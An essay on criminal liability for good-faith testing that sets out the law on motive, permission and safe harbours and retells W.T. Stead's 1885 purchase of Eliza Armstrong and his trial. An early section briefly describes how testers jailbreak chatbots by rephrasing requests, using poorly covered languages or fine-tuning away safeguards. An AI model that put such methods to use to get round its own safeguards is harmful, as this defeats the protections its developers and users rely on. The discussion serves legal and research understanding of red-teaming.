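# When a good-faith test breaks the law: W.T. Stead's 1885 conviction and safe harbour for AI red-teamers

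## The legal ideas: motive, intention, permission and safe harbour

In 1885 the London newspaper editor W.T. Stead arranged the purchase of a thirteen-year-old girl to prove that brothels could buy such girls, and he went to prison for abducting her. A researcher may also commit an offence by making an AI image generator produce illegal pictures, even if the aim is to prove that it can. Both cause the thing they want to expose and would like the law to take their reason into account. Whether it does depends on the offence, the stage the case has reached, and who, if anyone, gave permission beforehand.

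### Red teaming and the people who do it

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find out how it fails. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), the practice began as a strategic exercise in adversarial thinking and later became a technical one. In computer security, a red team has the organisation's permission to imitate an attack on it. AI researchers borrowed the term but dropped that condition. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) use it for tests by outsiders who may or may not have the company's consent.

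The term "red teaming" does not by itself establish whether the system's maker agreed to the test, which is usually the first thing a lawyer would want to know, and official definitions do not settle the question. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, describes a structured search for flaws, often in collaboration with the developer. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cyber-security agency, describes evaluation by third parties.

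Most of an attack on a chatbot is typing. Testers rephrase a forbidden request until the model complies (a "jailbreak"), or put it in a language that the developer's safety training barely covered. Some retrain the model slightly, through the developer's own programming interface, until its safeguards stop working. They are often looking for harmful content itself. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports an interview with a risk manager who described the job as testing in advance so that the AI does not put out such content. A successful test can therefore leave the tester with illegal material, such as a picture made by an image generator, whereas picking a lock to show that it is weak only leaves a door open.

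Developers' own staff do some of this work before release. Developers also hire contractors, and *Organization Matters* includes interviews with people at outsourcing firms that test other companies' systems. Government institutes test models too, usually by agreement with the developer, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes exercises open to the public, one of them run with a US government partner. Academics and journalists mostly test products already on the market through ordinary accounts, and few have permission. In a piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University that accompanies their paper, Longpre and colleagues note that only a fairly small group, chosen by the companies, has legal authorisation to test released models in this way.

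An *authorised tester* is a person or body that got permission before the test from someone entitled to give it. An *independent tester* neither works for the system's maker nor has the maker's specific permission. An *outsider* is a person or organisation that the test affects but that never agreed to it, such as a customer whose private messages appear in a chatbot's answer.

### Motive and intention

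Suppose a man opens a letter that he knows is addressed to his flatmate. His intention is to open her letter. His motive may be nosiness, or he may have noticed several unpaid electricity bills and want to stop the power going off. His intention is the same in either case.

Criminal courts are mainly concerned with intention. Most offences have a *mental element*, meaning the intention, knowledge or recklessness that the prosecution must prove on top of the act. The mental element can vary even within one statute, such as the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the UK's main hacking law. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crime in England and Wales, summarises the Act's offences in its *Media* guidelines for cases involving journalists. For the basic offence of unauthorised access, the accused must have known that the access was unauthorised and must have intended to obtain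 information about a program or data. Recklessness is not enough. Even a public-spirited tester therefore has the mental element if she enters a system that she knows is closed to her. She does not have it if she honestly believes that the owner agreed. For the separate offence of impairing a computer, recklessness is enough. A few offences require no mental element about a crucial fact. In some places, for example, an adult who has sex with a child is guilty even if he believed the child was older.

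Under the orthodox rule, motive has no bearing on guilt. Güver (2024) calls this the "Irrelevance Thesis" in *The Unity of Motive*. In England, the rule applied even to Frances Inglis, who killed her severely brain-injured son with an injection of heroin to end what she saw as his suffering. A jury convicted her of murder, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2010. According to Solicitors Journal's *At your mercy*, the court stressed that the law of murder does not distinguish between malevolent killing and killing out of love for a relative.

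Güver thinks the rule is wrong. He argues that a motive is the desire whose satisfaction completes what the person set out to do, and that motive, properly understood this way, gives a reason to consider it when deciding guilt. Earlier critics objected on moral grounds, for instance that the rule conflicts with ordinary judgements of blame. Courts have not adopted either argument as a general principle, so a tester could not safely rely on them.

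A more practical difficulty with the rule is that the line between motive and intention is not fixed. Güver recounts that some legal writers treat a motive as simply a further intention, the aim for which someone does the criminal act. A person who enters a building to steal has a motive for entering, and the law of burglary makes that aim part of the offence. Some writers have concluded that there is no deep principle here, and that criminal law takes account of some ends and disregards others. This view is more useful to a tester because it directs attention to the wording of the particular offence.

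### Where a good motive can count

A good motive can matter in the definition of the offence, through a defence, in the decision to prosecute, and in the sentence.

The definition helps when the crime requires a bad purpose. Under the Computer Misuse Act, unauthorised access with intent to commit a further offence carries up to five years in prison, compared with two for unauthorised access alone. Someone who breaks in only to report a security flaw lacks that intent, so she does not commit the more serious offence, though she may still be guilty of the lesser one.

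A *purpose defence* excuses an otherwise criminal act because the person did it for a stated purpose, such as preventing crime. Related defences depend on the public interest instead. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to obtain personal data without the consent of whoever controls them, but a person has a defence if the public interest justified doing so in the circumstances. Sincerity alone would not satisfy that test. Where the defence may apply, it can end a case before trial, because prosecutors should not charge without enough evidence to rebut it. However, English law has no general public-interest defence. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords ruled out such a defence under central parts of the Official Secrets Act 1989, and the CPS tells prosecutors to follow that ruling.

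*Prosecutorial discretion*, the power not to charge an offence that could be proved, leaves more room for motive. Prosecutors in England and Wales ask first whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction and then whether the public interest requires a prosecution. In media cases they weigh the public interest that the conduct served against its "overall criminality", which the guidelines judge by nine factors. One is motive, which can range from malice or financial gain to a belief that the conduct would serve the public. Others include the effect on the victim, whether the victim was under 18, and whether lawful means would have served equally well. The list is not exhaustive, and one factor can outweigh several others. A well-meaning tester who harmed a child, or who could have made the same point legally, would be in a weak position. The guidelines cover only journalists and the people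 who deal with them, so an academic tester would have to rely on the general code for prosecutors.

The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Its definition of good faith requires more than a good motive. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what she learns mainly to improve security or safety. Finding a flaw to extort money from the computer's owner does not qualify, even if the person calls it research.

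Two barristers, Bailin and Craven (2012), in *Prosecuting the Media*, object to leaving so much to prosecutors. Without a general public-interest defence, they argue, the public interest counts only indirectly. Discretion does let prosecutors respond to facts that no legislator foresaw. But an accused person can put a defence before a jury and insist on a verdict, and has no comparable right to a prosecutor's leniency. This difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to run a test.

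Sentencing comes only after conviction. Inglis received the mandatory life sentence for murder, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction but cut the minimum term from nine years to five (ObiterJ, 2010, *R v Frances Inglis*). Prosecutors may deliberately leave mitigating factors to this stage. The code in force at the time of *Purdy, R (on the application of) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2008), a High Court case about assisted suicide, advised that a prosecution should often go ahead despite some factors against it, with the court considering those factors at sentencing.

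### Three kinds of exposure

A tester can face a criminal charge, a civil suit, or action for breach of a company's terms, and a single test can lead to all three. For most people who test chatbots, prison is probably not the most likely risk.

The state brings criminal charges, and only the state can waive them, either through legislation or through a prosecutor's decision not to proceed. Forgiveness from a victim or a company does not bind the prosecutor. Longpre and colleagues say that company safe harbours protect researchers from civil but not criminal liability, and that knowingly generating some kinds of content can be illegal in certain jurisdictions even when the purpose is red teaming. That seems right for illegal images, because the developer's consent has no bearing on what makes an image illegal. It is a little too simple for hacking. The basic hacking offence is access *without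 authorisation*, so if a computer's owner really has authorised the access, that offence has not been committed and there is nothing to waive. Such permission covers only the owner's own systems.

A civil claim belongs to whoever suffered the injury, and only they can give it up. The claimant may be the developer, since the CFAA and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against getting round the technical locks on copyright works, both allow private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. But the claimant may also be an outsider, in which case the developer can promise very little. In the model promise that Longpre and colleagues drafted for AI companies, the company undertakes not to sue. If someone else sues, the company undertakes only to take steps to make known that the research was in good faith. That might help a tester in court, but it would not stop the case.

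A company's terms of service are a contract with its users, and they normally include a usage policy listing prohibited uses, commonly including jailbreaking. If a user breaks the terms, the company can sue for breach of contract or, much more easily, close the account without going to court. It can also waive the terms whenever it likes. Breaking them is not automatically a crime. Under the Department of Justice's 2022 policy, violating an access restriction in terms of service is not enough by itself for federal hacking charges. Account closure can still end a research project, since the best-known models are available only through an account.

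### Permission, excuse and safe harbour

If someone entitled to give permission does so before the test, a tester who stays within it does not violate that person's rights. An excuse is considered only after the tester has done what the law forbids, when a prosecutor, jury or judge decides what should follow. The tester therefore learns only once she is in trouble whether she will benefit from a defence, a decision not to charge or a lighter sentence.

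A *safe harbour* is a promise or rule, made in advance, that people will not be punished or sued for conduct that meets set conditions. Legislators often attach one to a vague standard, so that people know at least one lawful course of action. Longpre and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour for AI testing, under which an AI company agrees not to sue, and a technical one, under which it agrees not to suspend a tester's account. The conditions include reporting flaws promptly and leaving other people's data alone.

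The terms of a safe harbour, like those of a permission, are set before the test, but usually nobody decides whether a particular tester met them until afterwards. She may then have to justify her conduct, in court if necessary, and she loses the protection if she misjudged a condition. A tester with a signed letter of authorisation has less to worry about, but somebody had to choose her, and a developer that chooses its testers can leave out the people most likely to embarrass it. Independent testers want a safe harbour mainly because, if it is open to anyone who follows the rules, the developer can't pick its critics.

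Such promises are harder to obtain against criminal charges. Diane Pretty, who was terminally ill, asked the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the CPS, to undertake not to prosecute her husband if he helped her to die. The House of Lords held in 2001 that the Director had no power to do this, because the executive cannot suspend a law without Parliament's consent, and the High Court relied on that ruling in the Purdy case. On Debbie Purdy's further appeal in 2009, the Lords required the Director to publish the factors he would weigh in assisted-suicide cases, which gives people guidance but no immunity. The American policy on security research goes further by directing prosecutors not to charge a whole class of conduct, but a later administration could replace it, just as it replaced a policy from 2014. Longpre and colleagues accept that a safe harbour against criminal liability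 may have to be written into statute before anyone can count on it.

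## What Stead did in 1885 and how he tried to protect himself

In the spring of 1885 a girl of thirteen in England could legally consent to sex. Reformers had been trying for years to raise the age. After a long inquiry by a select committee, the House of Lords passed a Criminal Law Amendment Bill in 1883, but the House of Commons twice failed to pass it. In May 1885 MPs "talked out" a third attempt, meaning the debate ran on until there was no time left for a vote. With a general election coming, the bill seemed to have no chance of becoming law.

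Stead edited the Pall Mall Gazette, a London evening paper, and wanted the bill revived. In *The Maiden Tribute of Modern Babylon I*, the first article from his inquiry, he explained that MPs had dismissed the Lords' evidence from 1882 because they thought things had changed since. He and two or three helpers spent four weeks updating that evidence.

The Home Secretary, Sir William Harcourt, supported the bill but would not let police officers talk to a reporter, according to *W.T. Stead’s Opening Statement*, the text of Stead's speech to the jury on the online archive Attacking the Devil. So Stead invited a former officer to his office, Howard Vincent, who had been Director of Criminal Investigations at Scotland Yard. Vincent told him that money could buy an innocent girl in a London brothel, and that many such girls did not know why they were there. When Stead said this was enough to raise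 hell, Vincent answered that it did not even raise the neighbours.

An MP whom Stead consulted thought otherwise. He offered to supply a hundred virgins at £25 each and said that every one of them would know what she was doing. So people who claimed to know the trade disagreed about whether the girls were willing, and Stead had no first-hand knowledge to settle it. He had also heard that a man had raped a girl just under thirteen in a particular brothel while she cried for her mother. In a statement published that August, he called this "a matter of evidence not of knowledge". The statement appears in *The Eliza Armstrong Case*, a report of the magistrate's hearings at Bow Street by his own paper, the Pall Mall Gazette. Stead decided to buy a girl himself and take her through the same steps, stopping just before the crime.

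### The purchase

For this he needed someone brothel-keepers would trust. Rebecca Jarrett, a woman of about forty, had kept brothels in Manchester, Bristol and London. According to Attacking the Devil's *Mr. Charles Russell Q.C on Rebecca Jarrett*, her barrister told the jury that a man of position had seduced her at fifteen and then abandoned her. She had turned to the Salvation Army, an evangelical Christian movement, in January 1885, and by May the campaigner Josephine Butler had taken her in at Winchester.

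Butler sent Jarrett to Stead on 25 May with a letter telling her to answer his questions. Jarrett described the meeting in Attacking the Devil's *The Evidence of Rebecca Jarrett*. She told Stead that she had procured girls of thirteen and fourteen for customers, and that brothels drugged such girls. He said this was too bad to be believed unless she could do it again. When she objected, he said he would not accept that she was a changed woman unless she made amends. She wanted to ask Butler first. In her earlier testimony, transcribed by Attacking the Devil, she said Stead refused to let her go home and promised to write to Butler himself. Bramwell Booth, the Salvation Army's chief of staff, told her to do whatever Stead asked.

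Stead set one limit that might have protected outsiders. Jarrett was to look for a girl whom a brothel already had "on stock or on hand", so that he would not draw in a child who was otherwise safe. She tried Whitechapel, in the East End, three times. Two girls failed to turn up at Waterloo Station, and another ran away after receiving £2. Jarrett then said she would have to go among her old friends, and the limit seems to have lapsed.

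On Tuesday 2 June Jarrett called on Nancy Broughton, who had worked with her in the laundry at Claridge's Hotel and lived in Charles Street, in a poor part of Marylebone. She rejected two girls as too old. Eliza Armstrong, a chimney sweep's daughter who had turned thirteen in April, was outside minding the baby. Eliza's mother, Elizabeth, refused to let her go but changed her mind the next day, 3 June, which was Derby Day.

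The two women gave irreconcilable accounts of why. Mrs Armstrong told the magistrate that Jarrett had posed as a commercial traveller's wife who was lame and needed a girl to kneel and clean. Eliza was to write every week and see her mother once a month. Mrs Armstrong said the only money she received was a shilling for the baby. In *The Evidence of Mrs. Broughton*, published by Attacking the Devil, Broughton also said that the work was cleaning carpets and oilcloth.

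Jarrett swore that she had told Mrs Armstrong she kept a brothel and wanted a "pure" girl for an immoral life. She said that nobody named a price, but that she gave Broughton £2, with another £2 to follow if Eliza proved to be a virgin, and gave the mother a sovereign (£1). These sums make up the famous £5. The judge, Henry Lopes, asked why a neighbour should get £4 for someone else's child when the mother got £1. Jarrett's only answer was that Broughton had found the girl for her.

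Nobody on either side claimed to have asked Eliza's father, Charles. He came home that evening, learned that she had gone into service, and hit his wife.

### Twenty-seven hours

Eliza told the magistrate what happened next. Jarrett bought her boots, a frock and a hat, and they left by omnibus at about three in the afternoon, while her mother was taking a key round to the school. At a house in Albany Street they had tea with Stead, whose name Eliza did not know. Jarrett then took her by cab to Louise Mourez, a French midwife, who examined her intimately to certify that she was a virgin. Nobody had told Eliza about the examination beforehand, and she tried to get away. Afterwards she told Jarrett that Mourez was a "dirty" woman. According to Stead's article, Mourez charged a guinea for the verbal certificate and £1 10s for a small bottle of chloroform.

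From there they went to a brothel in Poland Street, off Oxford Street. Two men went in ahead of them. Eliza later identified one as Sampson Jacques, who worked for Stead. The landlady came up to the bedroom and did not object to a child. Jarrett put Eliza to bed, held a handkerchief to her nose, told her it was scent and urged her to sniff. Eliza threw it aside. Then she heard a man's voice beyond the bed curtains and screamed.

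The man was Stead, who later said he had come in to make sure she was asleep. He left at once. Jarrett told Eliza to get dressed because there were too many men in the house, and they spent the rest of the night elsewhere. In the morning Stead saw them off at a railway station with Madame Combe, a Salvation Army worker. They reached Paris around six in the evening, about twenty-seven hours after Eliza had left home. Jarrett went back to England the following day, saying she was going to get the house ready. Eliza stayed and sold the War Cry, the Salvation Army's newspaper, in the streets.

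### The article and the mother's search

The Gazette published the first part of "The Maiden Tribute of Modern Babylon" on Monday 6 July. Its last section, headed "A Child of Thirteen Bought for £5", told the story of "Lily", whose drunken mother sells her through a brothel-keeper. In the closing scene the purchaser enters her bedroom and locks the door. The child cries out that there is a man in the room and begs to go home, and then there is silence. Stead did not tell his readers that he was the purchaser, or that he had walked straight out. Most readers must have assumed that the man raped her.

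By then Mrs Armstrong had gone a month without a letter from her daughter. Madame Combe had told Eliza not to put an address on her letters, and the first one never reached her mother. Stead evidently received it, since his article quoted a verse from it. Jarrett had written to Broughton on 10 June that Eliza was happy and staying with her in Winchester.

Neighbours showed Mrs Armstrong the article on the Thursday. In Attacking the Devil's *The Evidence of Mrs. Elizabeth Armstrong*, she said she recognised Eliza from the mention of Derby Day and her school treats, and went to the police court the next day. Harry Poland, who opened the prosecution's case at Bow Street, said that at about this time Combe's son, a Salvation Army lieutenant of twenty-three, took Eliza on an overnight journey to a family nearly 400 miles south of Paris. He said that police searched in Winchester on 15 July and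 found nobody, and that Booth told them the next day that he did not know where the child was.

On 1 August Mrs Armstrong went to see Booth. According to Poland, Booth said that she could not have her child back and asked whether she had £100, the cost of sending Eliza away. He offered her Eliza's wages, which she refused, and finally gave her the address. On 19 August her husband set out for France with a police officer, but found that two Salvation Army men had just taken Eliza back towards Paris. Mother and daughter met on 24 August at Stead's house in Wimbledon, eighty-two days after the omnibus left. Jacques suggested leaving Eliza in their care. When her mother refused, he paid double wages, and she signed a paper saying that she had received her daughter "safe and sound".

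Two days earlier Stead had written to Mrs Armstrong that he had only just learned she wanted Eliza back and had always been willing to return her. This is hard to accept, because an item of 13 July from his own newspaper, preserved by Attacking the Devil under the title "A Missing Daughter", begins with a poor woman returning to the Marylebone magistrate for advice.

### Stead's precautions

Stead expected trouble, so before the purchase he asked a solicitor named Shaen how many years' hard labour he would get if the police caught him. By Stead's account, Shaen replied that the plan was not a crime. It might become one if Stead had criminal intent, but he had none, though a jury would have to decide the point. Stead later offered this conversation as proof that he had never meant to break the law. The legal advice was shaky. Shaen seems to have understood "criminal intent" as a wicked purpose,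 which is a matter of motive. Stead certainly intended to remove a girl from her home, although he had a better reason than most people who do so.

Shaen also suggested confiding in some person of note. Stead thought of an MP, decided that an MP might not be good enough, and went to the Archbishop of Canterbury. When the Archbishop tried to talk him out of it, Stead replied that he had come to announce a decision and did not want advice. He wanted a witness of the highest standing who could confirm that he had declared his purpose in advance, so that nobody could accuse him of inventing it after his arrest. This was good evidence of sincerity, but it did not give him permission, because the Archbishop had no authority over the Armstrongs' child. The Archbishop could also have testified that Stead went ahead after a warning.

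Other measures were meant to keep Eliza safe. Stead said that he kept watch over her from when she left the midwife until she was in a respectable house for the night, and that everyone took care to keep the purpose from her. He told Jarrett that the girl would eventually join her in Winchester, and that Jarrett could one day take her home to show that no harm had come to her. Booth told Mrs Armstrong that he had a doctor's certificate that Eliza was "pure" when he received her. Eliza told the magistrate that no doctor had examined her, so either the certificate did not exist or she did not know how Booth had got it.

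As proof of good faith, Stead also offered in the article itself to give names, dates and places in confidence to any of six men, including two archbishops, Lord Shaftesbury and Vincent. In return he wanted an assurance that nobody would use the information to expose or prosecute individuals. He would not deal with ministers, because their duties might prevent them from promising this. In effect he was trying to arrange a private safe harbour for his informants, but none of the six could bind a prosecutor.

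The offer led to the Mansion House Committee, named after the Lord Mayor of London's residence. Stead told it the whole story of Eliza, and Jarrett, Broughton and Mrs Armstrong all appeared before it. He later asked the jury whether a man who suspected the purchase was a fraud would have volunteered for such scrutiny. If any member had said the mother's consent was doubtful, he would at once have taken steps to return the child, but none did. This is probably his best evidence that he honestly believed Jarrett. Still, Eliza was already in France when the committee met, so its members' silence could not have authorised anything. The committee also gave Stead the chance to see Mrs Armstrong for himself, but he put her distress down to drink.

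When the police charged Jarrett on 2 September, Stead was on holiday in Switzerland. He telegraphed that she had been "only my unwilling agent" and that he alone should bear any punishment. His offer was generous but did not help her. Poland told the magistrate that the law does not let one man take over responsibility for other people's crimes.

Despite this care, Stead never had anyone but Jarrett check that the mother had agreed. He got no signed paper from the mother, and Jarrett said he took no notes of what Jarrett reported to him. Sending a second visitor to Charles Street on 3 June might have given the plan away. By 5 June Eliza was in Paris and the demonstration was over, so that risk no longer excused his failure to check.

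### Procuration or abduction

At the trial Stead argued that he had aimed at "procuration and not abduction". Procuration meant obtaining a girl for someone else's sexual use. Abduction, in his case, meant taking an unmarried girl under sixteen from her parents against their will. He pointed out that abduction was already a crime, so he had nothing to gain by showing that people could commit it. He wanted to change the law on procuring innocent girls. In his article he complained that girls over thirteen had almost no protection, because a girl's consent counted in law even if it was obtained by fraud or she did not understand what she was consenting to.

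This is a convincing account of Stead's aim, but it does not settle whether he also abducted Eliza. That depended on what her parents had agreed to, and he had only Jarrett's word for it. If Mrs Armstrong had knowingly sold her daughter, Stead had the proof he wanted and could at least argue that he had not taken Eliza against a parent's will. He had neither the proof nor that argument if Jarrett had tricked Mrs Armstrong.

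His explanation for keeping Eliza had the same weakness. He conceded that the money had not made him her parent, and said he would have returned her whenever her mother asked. He said that if he had overstepped by keeping her, he had only anticipated the new Act, under which a mother who consented to her child's seduction could lose guardianship. But that would justify him only if Eliza's mother had consented.

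### What it did to the Armstrongs

In his August statement Stead said that Eliza had suffered no inconvenience apart from the "momentary surprise" of the midwife's examination. He blamed the family's distress on outside meddling, saying he had never meant to publish any names. Neither claim is very persuasive. A strange woman had handled Eliza against her will, another had tried to drug her, and she had screamed when she heard a man in her bedroom. In the south of France she cried when she learned that the two Salvation Army men would take her away. Her mother would still have been waiting for letters even if no newspaper had taken an interest.

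Changing Eliza's name to Lily did not hide the family either. In Attacking the Devil's *The Evidence of Mr. Charles Armstrong*, the father said neighbours told him every day that his wife had sold the girl, and they called him as bad as she was. He could not read the article, but he heard other men reading it aloud and laughing. Mrs Armstrong did not dare tell him she thought Lily was Eliza, because she expected him to hit her. At the hearings that followed, defence lawyers went through Mrs Armstrong's five fines, three of them for drunkenness, to show what sort of mother she was. The Spectator reported on 14 November that the judge had spoken of an "irreparable injury" to both parents.

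Eliza's later life went better than one might expect. Poland raised money from the public for the family, and she went to a home in Wanstead that trained girls for domestic service. The British Library's *Eliza Armstrong* (2016) records that she won a prize there for good conduct in 1886 and by 1889 had a position with a family in the country. She seems to have married twice and had ten children, and she was still exchanging friendly letters with Stead in 1906. Her forgiveness, if that is what it was, is to his credit, but it does not mean she consented in 1885.

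### Jarrett as a witness

Stead stressed that Jarrett had no financial interest in the purchase, though his money passed through her hands. But she had other reasons to succeed, because he had made the purchase a test of whether her repentance was real. She had already failed in Whitechapel, and on the Tuesday night she had to tell him that another mother had refused. In Attacking the Devil's *Mr. Justice Henry Charles Lopes' Summing-up*, the judge pointed out to the jury that she would have "lost caste" with Stead if she had failed again. She therefore had a reason to report a sale whether or not there was one. She may also have dropped hints and persuaded herself that Mrs Armstrong understood them, although the conversation she described on oath was much blunter.

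No other witness or document supported Jarrett's account of the sale. Under cross-examination she gave addresses for her old brothels, but later refused to stand by them, complaining that the prosecution had forced the lie out of her. Butler, who remained loyal to her, suggested that she had wavered to protect people from her past. That may be true, but it would not make her testimony more reliable.

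The published story differed even from Jarrett's own account, though Stead had vouched for the "absolute accuracy" of every fact in it. In the article, a brothel-keeper bought Lily from her mother for a sovereign and then sold her on. Jarrett admitted that this was a mistake, and that she had never known Broughton to do anything immoral. The article also said the mother was so drunk at the parting that she hardly recognised her daughter. Jarrett testified that the mother was out, while Eliza remembered a kiss at the door. Stead himself wrote in August that Lily "was not" Eliza, because the rape belonged to another girl's story. Yet he had used Eliza's letter, school outings and Derby Day in his account of Lily. Readers of the paper on 6 July could not have told which parts came from which child.

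Some parts of the test are better supported, because the defendants accepted that Eliza was truthful and she testified to the examination, the handkerchief and the visit to the brothel. Even on the prosecution's version, a stranger with a plausible story got a thirteen-year-old away from home, past a midwife, into a brothel and out of the country in little more than a day. That was a serious finding about how easily deception worked, but Stead published a different one, that a mother had sold her child. Nor could one purchase by a determined buyer show how often such things happened.

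### The Act of 1885

The articles caused an uproar. W.H. Smith, which controlled the railway and street news-stalls, refused to sell the paper, so newsboys and Salvation Army volunteers sold it instead. Second-hand copies fetched up to a shilling, twelve times the usual price. Crowds marched to Hyde Park to demand the bill. MPs took it up again within days and gave it a third reading on 7 August, and it became law as the Criminal Law Amendment Act on 14 August. The Act raised the age of consent for girls from thirteen to sixteen and made it easier to prosecute brothel-keepers.

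Stead probably deserves most of the credit for the Act's timing and much less for its content, though some people called it Stead's Act. Butler and other campaigners had spent years on the cause, the Lords had gathered the evidence, and a bill was already before Parliament. Stead added pressure when MPs were about to drop it again. It is hard to say how much the purchase of Eliza contributed, because it took up only the last section of a long first instalment, after interviews with brothel-keepers, a midwife and the unnamed police officer. Those interviews might have been enough to get the bill passed.

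The historian Stephen Robertson notes in *Age of Consent Laws* that the series put the age of consent on reformers' agendas throughout the English-speaking world and tied the issue closely to prostitution. Antony Simpson, a critic of the articles, argues that Stead insisted on the victims' innocence and passed over evidence of sex with girls under thirteen because he wanted a simple story of rich men exploiting the poor. Stead's focus on prostitution left out more common kinds of sexual abuse, which did not fit that story. He conceded in the first article that most women selling sex in London had not entered prostitution through organised rape, but readers were more likely to remember Lily.

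## The trial: why a good motive was no answer

On 2 September, nineteen days after the Criminal Law Amendment Act became law, Jarrett stood in the dock at Bow Street. The charge sheet, which the Pall Mall Gazette printed, listed four offences: abducting a girl under sixteen, stealing a child under fourteen, indecently assaulting Eliza, and giving her a "noxious thing" with intent to injure or annoy her. The prosecution also brought charges against Stead, Jacques, Booth, Madame Combe and Mourez, the midwife. When Stead tried to make a long statement in his defence, the magistrate stopped him and said that an editor could publish it in his own newspaper, which Stead did. The magistrate then sent all six for trial, though he cleared Booth and Combe of any part in the indecent assault.

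The trial opened at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, on 23 October. The Attorney-General, Sir Richard Webster, led the prosecution and began with abduction alone. In *Mr. Webster's Opening Statement*, he told the jury he had chosen the lesser offence because a recent statute allowed people accused of it to testify. Most defendants in English criminal trials could not yet do so. The statute was evidently the Criminal Law Amendment Act, so a law Stead had campaigned for allowed him to testify.

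Webster's choice also made his job easier, because abduction did not require an intent to deprive the parents of their child. Child-stealing, under section 56 of the Irish Statute Book's *Offences Against The Person Act, 1861*, required force or fraud and, in a case like this one, that intent. Stead could have answered that he had always been willing to give Eliza back.

### What the prosecution had to prove

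Section 55 of the same Act made it an offence to unlawfully take an unmarried girl under sixteen, or cause someone to take her, out of the possession and against the will of her father, mother or anyone else with lawful care of her. The maximum sentence was two years, with or without hard labour. The prosecution did not have to prove force, a sexual purpose or any objection from the girl.

Section 55 did not make the taker's purpose part of the crime, but Parliament did so for a different offence in 1885. Section 7 of the *Criminal Law Amendment Act, 1885* (Irish Statute Book) punished anyone who took a girl under eighteen from her parents, but only if he intended some man to have unlawful sex with her. Stead never intended that, so he would have been innocent of the new offence.

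Lopes summed up on 7 November. In the text on Attacking the Devil, he put four questions to the jury about Stead and Jarrett:

1. Did they take Eliza out of her father's possession?
2. Did Jarrett get the mother to let her go by pretending to want a servant?
3. Did the mother agree to Eliza's going for immoral purposes?
4. If Eliza went for immoral purposes, was that against her father's will?

The defence admitted that Eliza had been in her father's possession, so the jury could give only one answer on that point. Lopes said the pretence about a servant was probably "quite immaterial", and that he was asking about it for reasons he need not explain. Stead and Jarrett were not entitled to an acquittal unless the jury thought the father had consented to her being taken.

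The statute mentions the mother too, but the charge named Eliza's father, Charles Armstrong, as the person with lawful care of her, and Victorian law gave a father the right to possession of his young daughter. Much therefore depended on him, even though he was out when Eliza left.

Stead had seen the difficulty. When he cross-examined Armstrong, in evidence also published by Attacking the Devil, Armstrong agreed that he left everything to his wife and that she had full power to act for him. Stead presumably meant to show that a sale by the mother would count as consent by the father. But a man who lets his wife find their daughter a job has not agreed to let her sell the girl to a brothel. Lopes also reminded the jury that Armstrong had hit his wife for sending Eliza into service without telling him, which made it hard to believe that he had consented to her sale.

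### Fraud and motive

Lopes then assumed, for the sake of argument, that Eliza had been in her mother's possession. Even then, if Jarrett said she wanted a servant when she really wanted a girl for an experiment, the mother's agreement was void because fraud annuls consent.

Stead might have been convicted under this ruling even if everything had gone to plan. On Jarrett's own account, she told Mrs Armstrong that Eliza was going to an immoral life. That was also untrue, since Stead meant to send the girl somewhere safe. Read literally, the rule would annul consent obtained by that lie too. One could reply that a mother who agrees to the worse thing has no complaint about the better one, and Lopes did not have to decide the point. Still, anyone who runs a test under a false pretext risks the same problem, because whoever gives permission is agreeing to something other than the test.

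Lopes had been warning Stead about motive since the defence opened. Attacking the Devil records him interrupting Stead's speech to explain the prosecution's position that Stead had overstepped the law even if his motives were "honest, high-minded, and pure". *The Armstrong Trial*, a fuller newspaper account in New Zealand's online archive Papers Past, reports Lopes saying that motive has nothing to do with the crime charged but may have much to do with what follows a conviction. Stead agreed, then continued explaining his motives.

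In the summing-up, Lopes told the jury that those motives were no answer to the charge, however philanthropic the jurors assumed them to be. If people could break the law whenever they thought some good might come of it, he said, the country would be governed by the "caprice, sentiment, and, perhaps, the passion of individuals".

He gave two examples. Some people honestly believe that over-indulgent parents harm their children, and others believe that anyone who does not share their religion will be eternally damned. He asked whether either belief would entitle them to take a child from its parents.

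The examples work well against a defence of sincerity, because the religious zealot is as sincere as Stead was and believes he is preventing something far worse. They are weaker against a rule that excused only the exposure of serious crime, on condition that no child came to harm. Few people in court would have called the rape of children a matter of opinion, and such a rule would not help the zealot. But Parliament had not written one, and Stead would have had trouble meeting its conditions, given what happened to Eliza at the midwife's.

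### What Stead had to know

Section 55 still had a mental element. The leading case was *Regina v. Prince*, which sixteen judges of the Court for Crown Cases Reserved decided in 1875. Henry Prince had taken Annie Phillips, who was not yet fourteen, away from her father. She looked much older than sixteen and had told Prince she was eighteen. The jury found that he reasonably believed her, but fifteen of the judges upheld his conviction.

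The judges gave different reasons. Baron Bramwell, with five others, said that taking a young girl from her father without lawful cause was wrong in itself, even if the taker was a woman "with a good motive", so the taker ran the risk that the girl would turn out to be under sixteen. Mr Justice Blackburn, with seven others, relied on the wording and history of the statute. It did not contain the word "knowingly", and they said that adding it would weaken the parents' protection. Mr Justice Denman reached the same result separately. Only Mr Justice Brett dissented. He thought a person commits no crime if his conduct would not be criminal on the facts he reasonably believes to be true.

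Prince, however, was mistaken about the girl's age. Bramwell said that a man would have no guilty mind if he wrongly believed he had the father's consent, or if he did not know the girl was in anyone's care.

The court had already acquitted someone on the second of those grounds in *R v Hibbert* (1869), which Brett discussed. Hibbert met two girls on their way to Sunday school, induced them to go to Manchester and seduced one in a public house. He did not know whether she had parents and did not ask. The court quashed his conviction because the jury had not found that he knew, or had reason to believe, that she was in the care of her father, her mother or anyone else. Hibbert went free despite his bad motives, but Stead, whose motives were probably excellent, could not rely on the same ground because he knew that Eliza had parents.

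Brett also described *R v Tinkler* (1859), in which Tinkler took a child from the woman looking after her. The judge told the jury to acquit if Tinkler honestly believed he had a right to custody, even though he had none. The judge also noted that the prosecution had not suggested any improper motive. Tinkler's decent motive made his account of what he believed more credible, but it did not excuse him.

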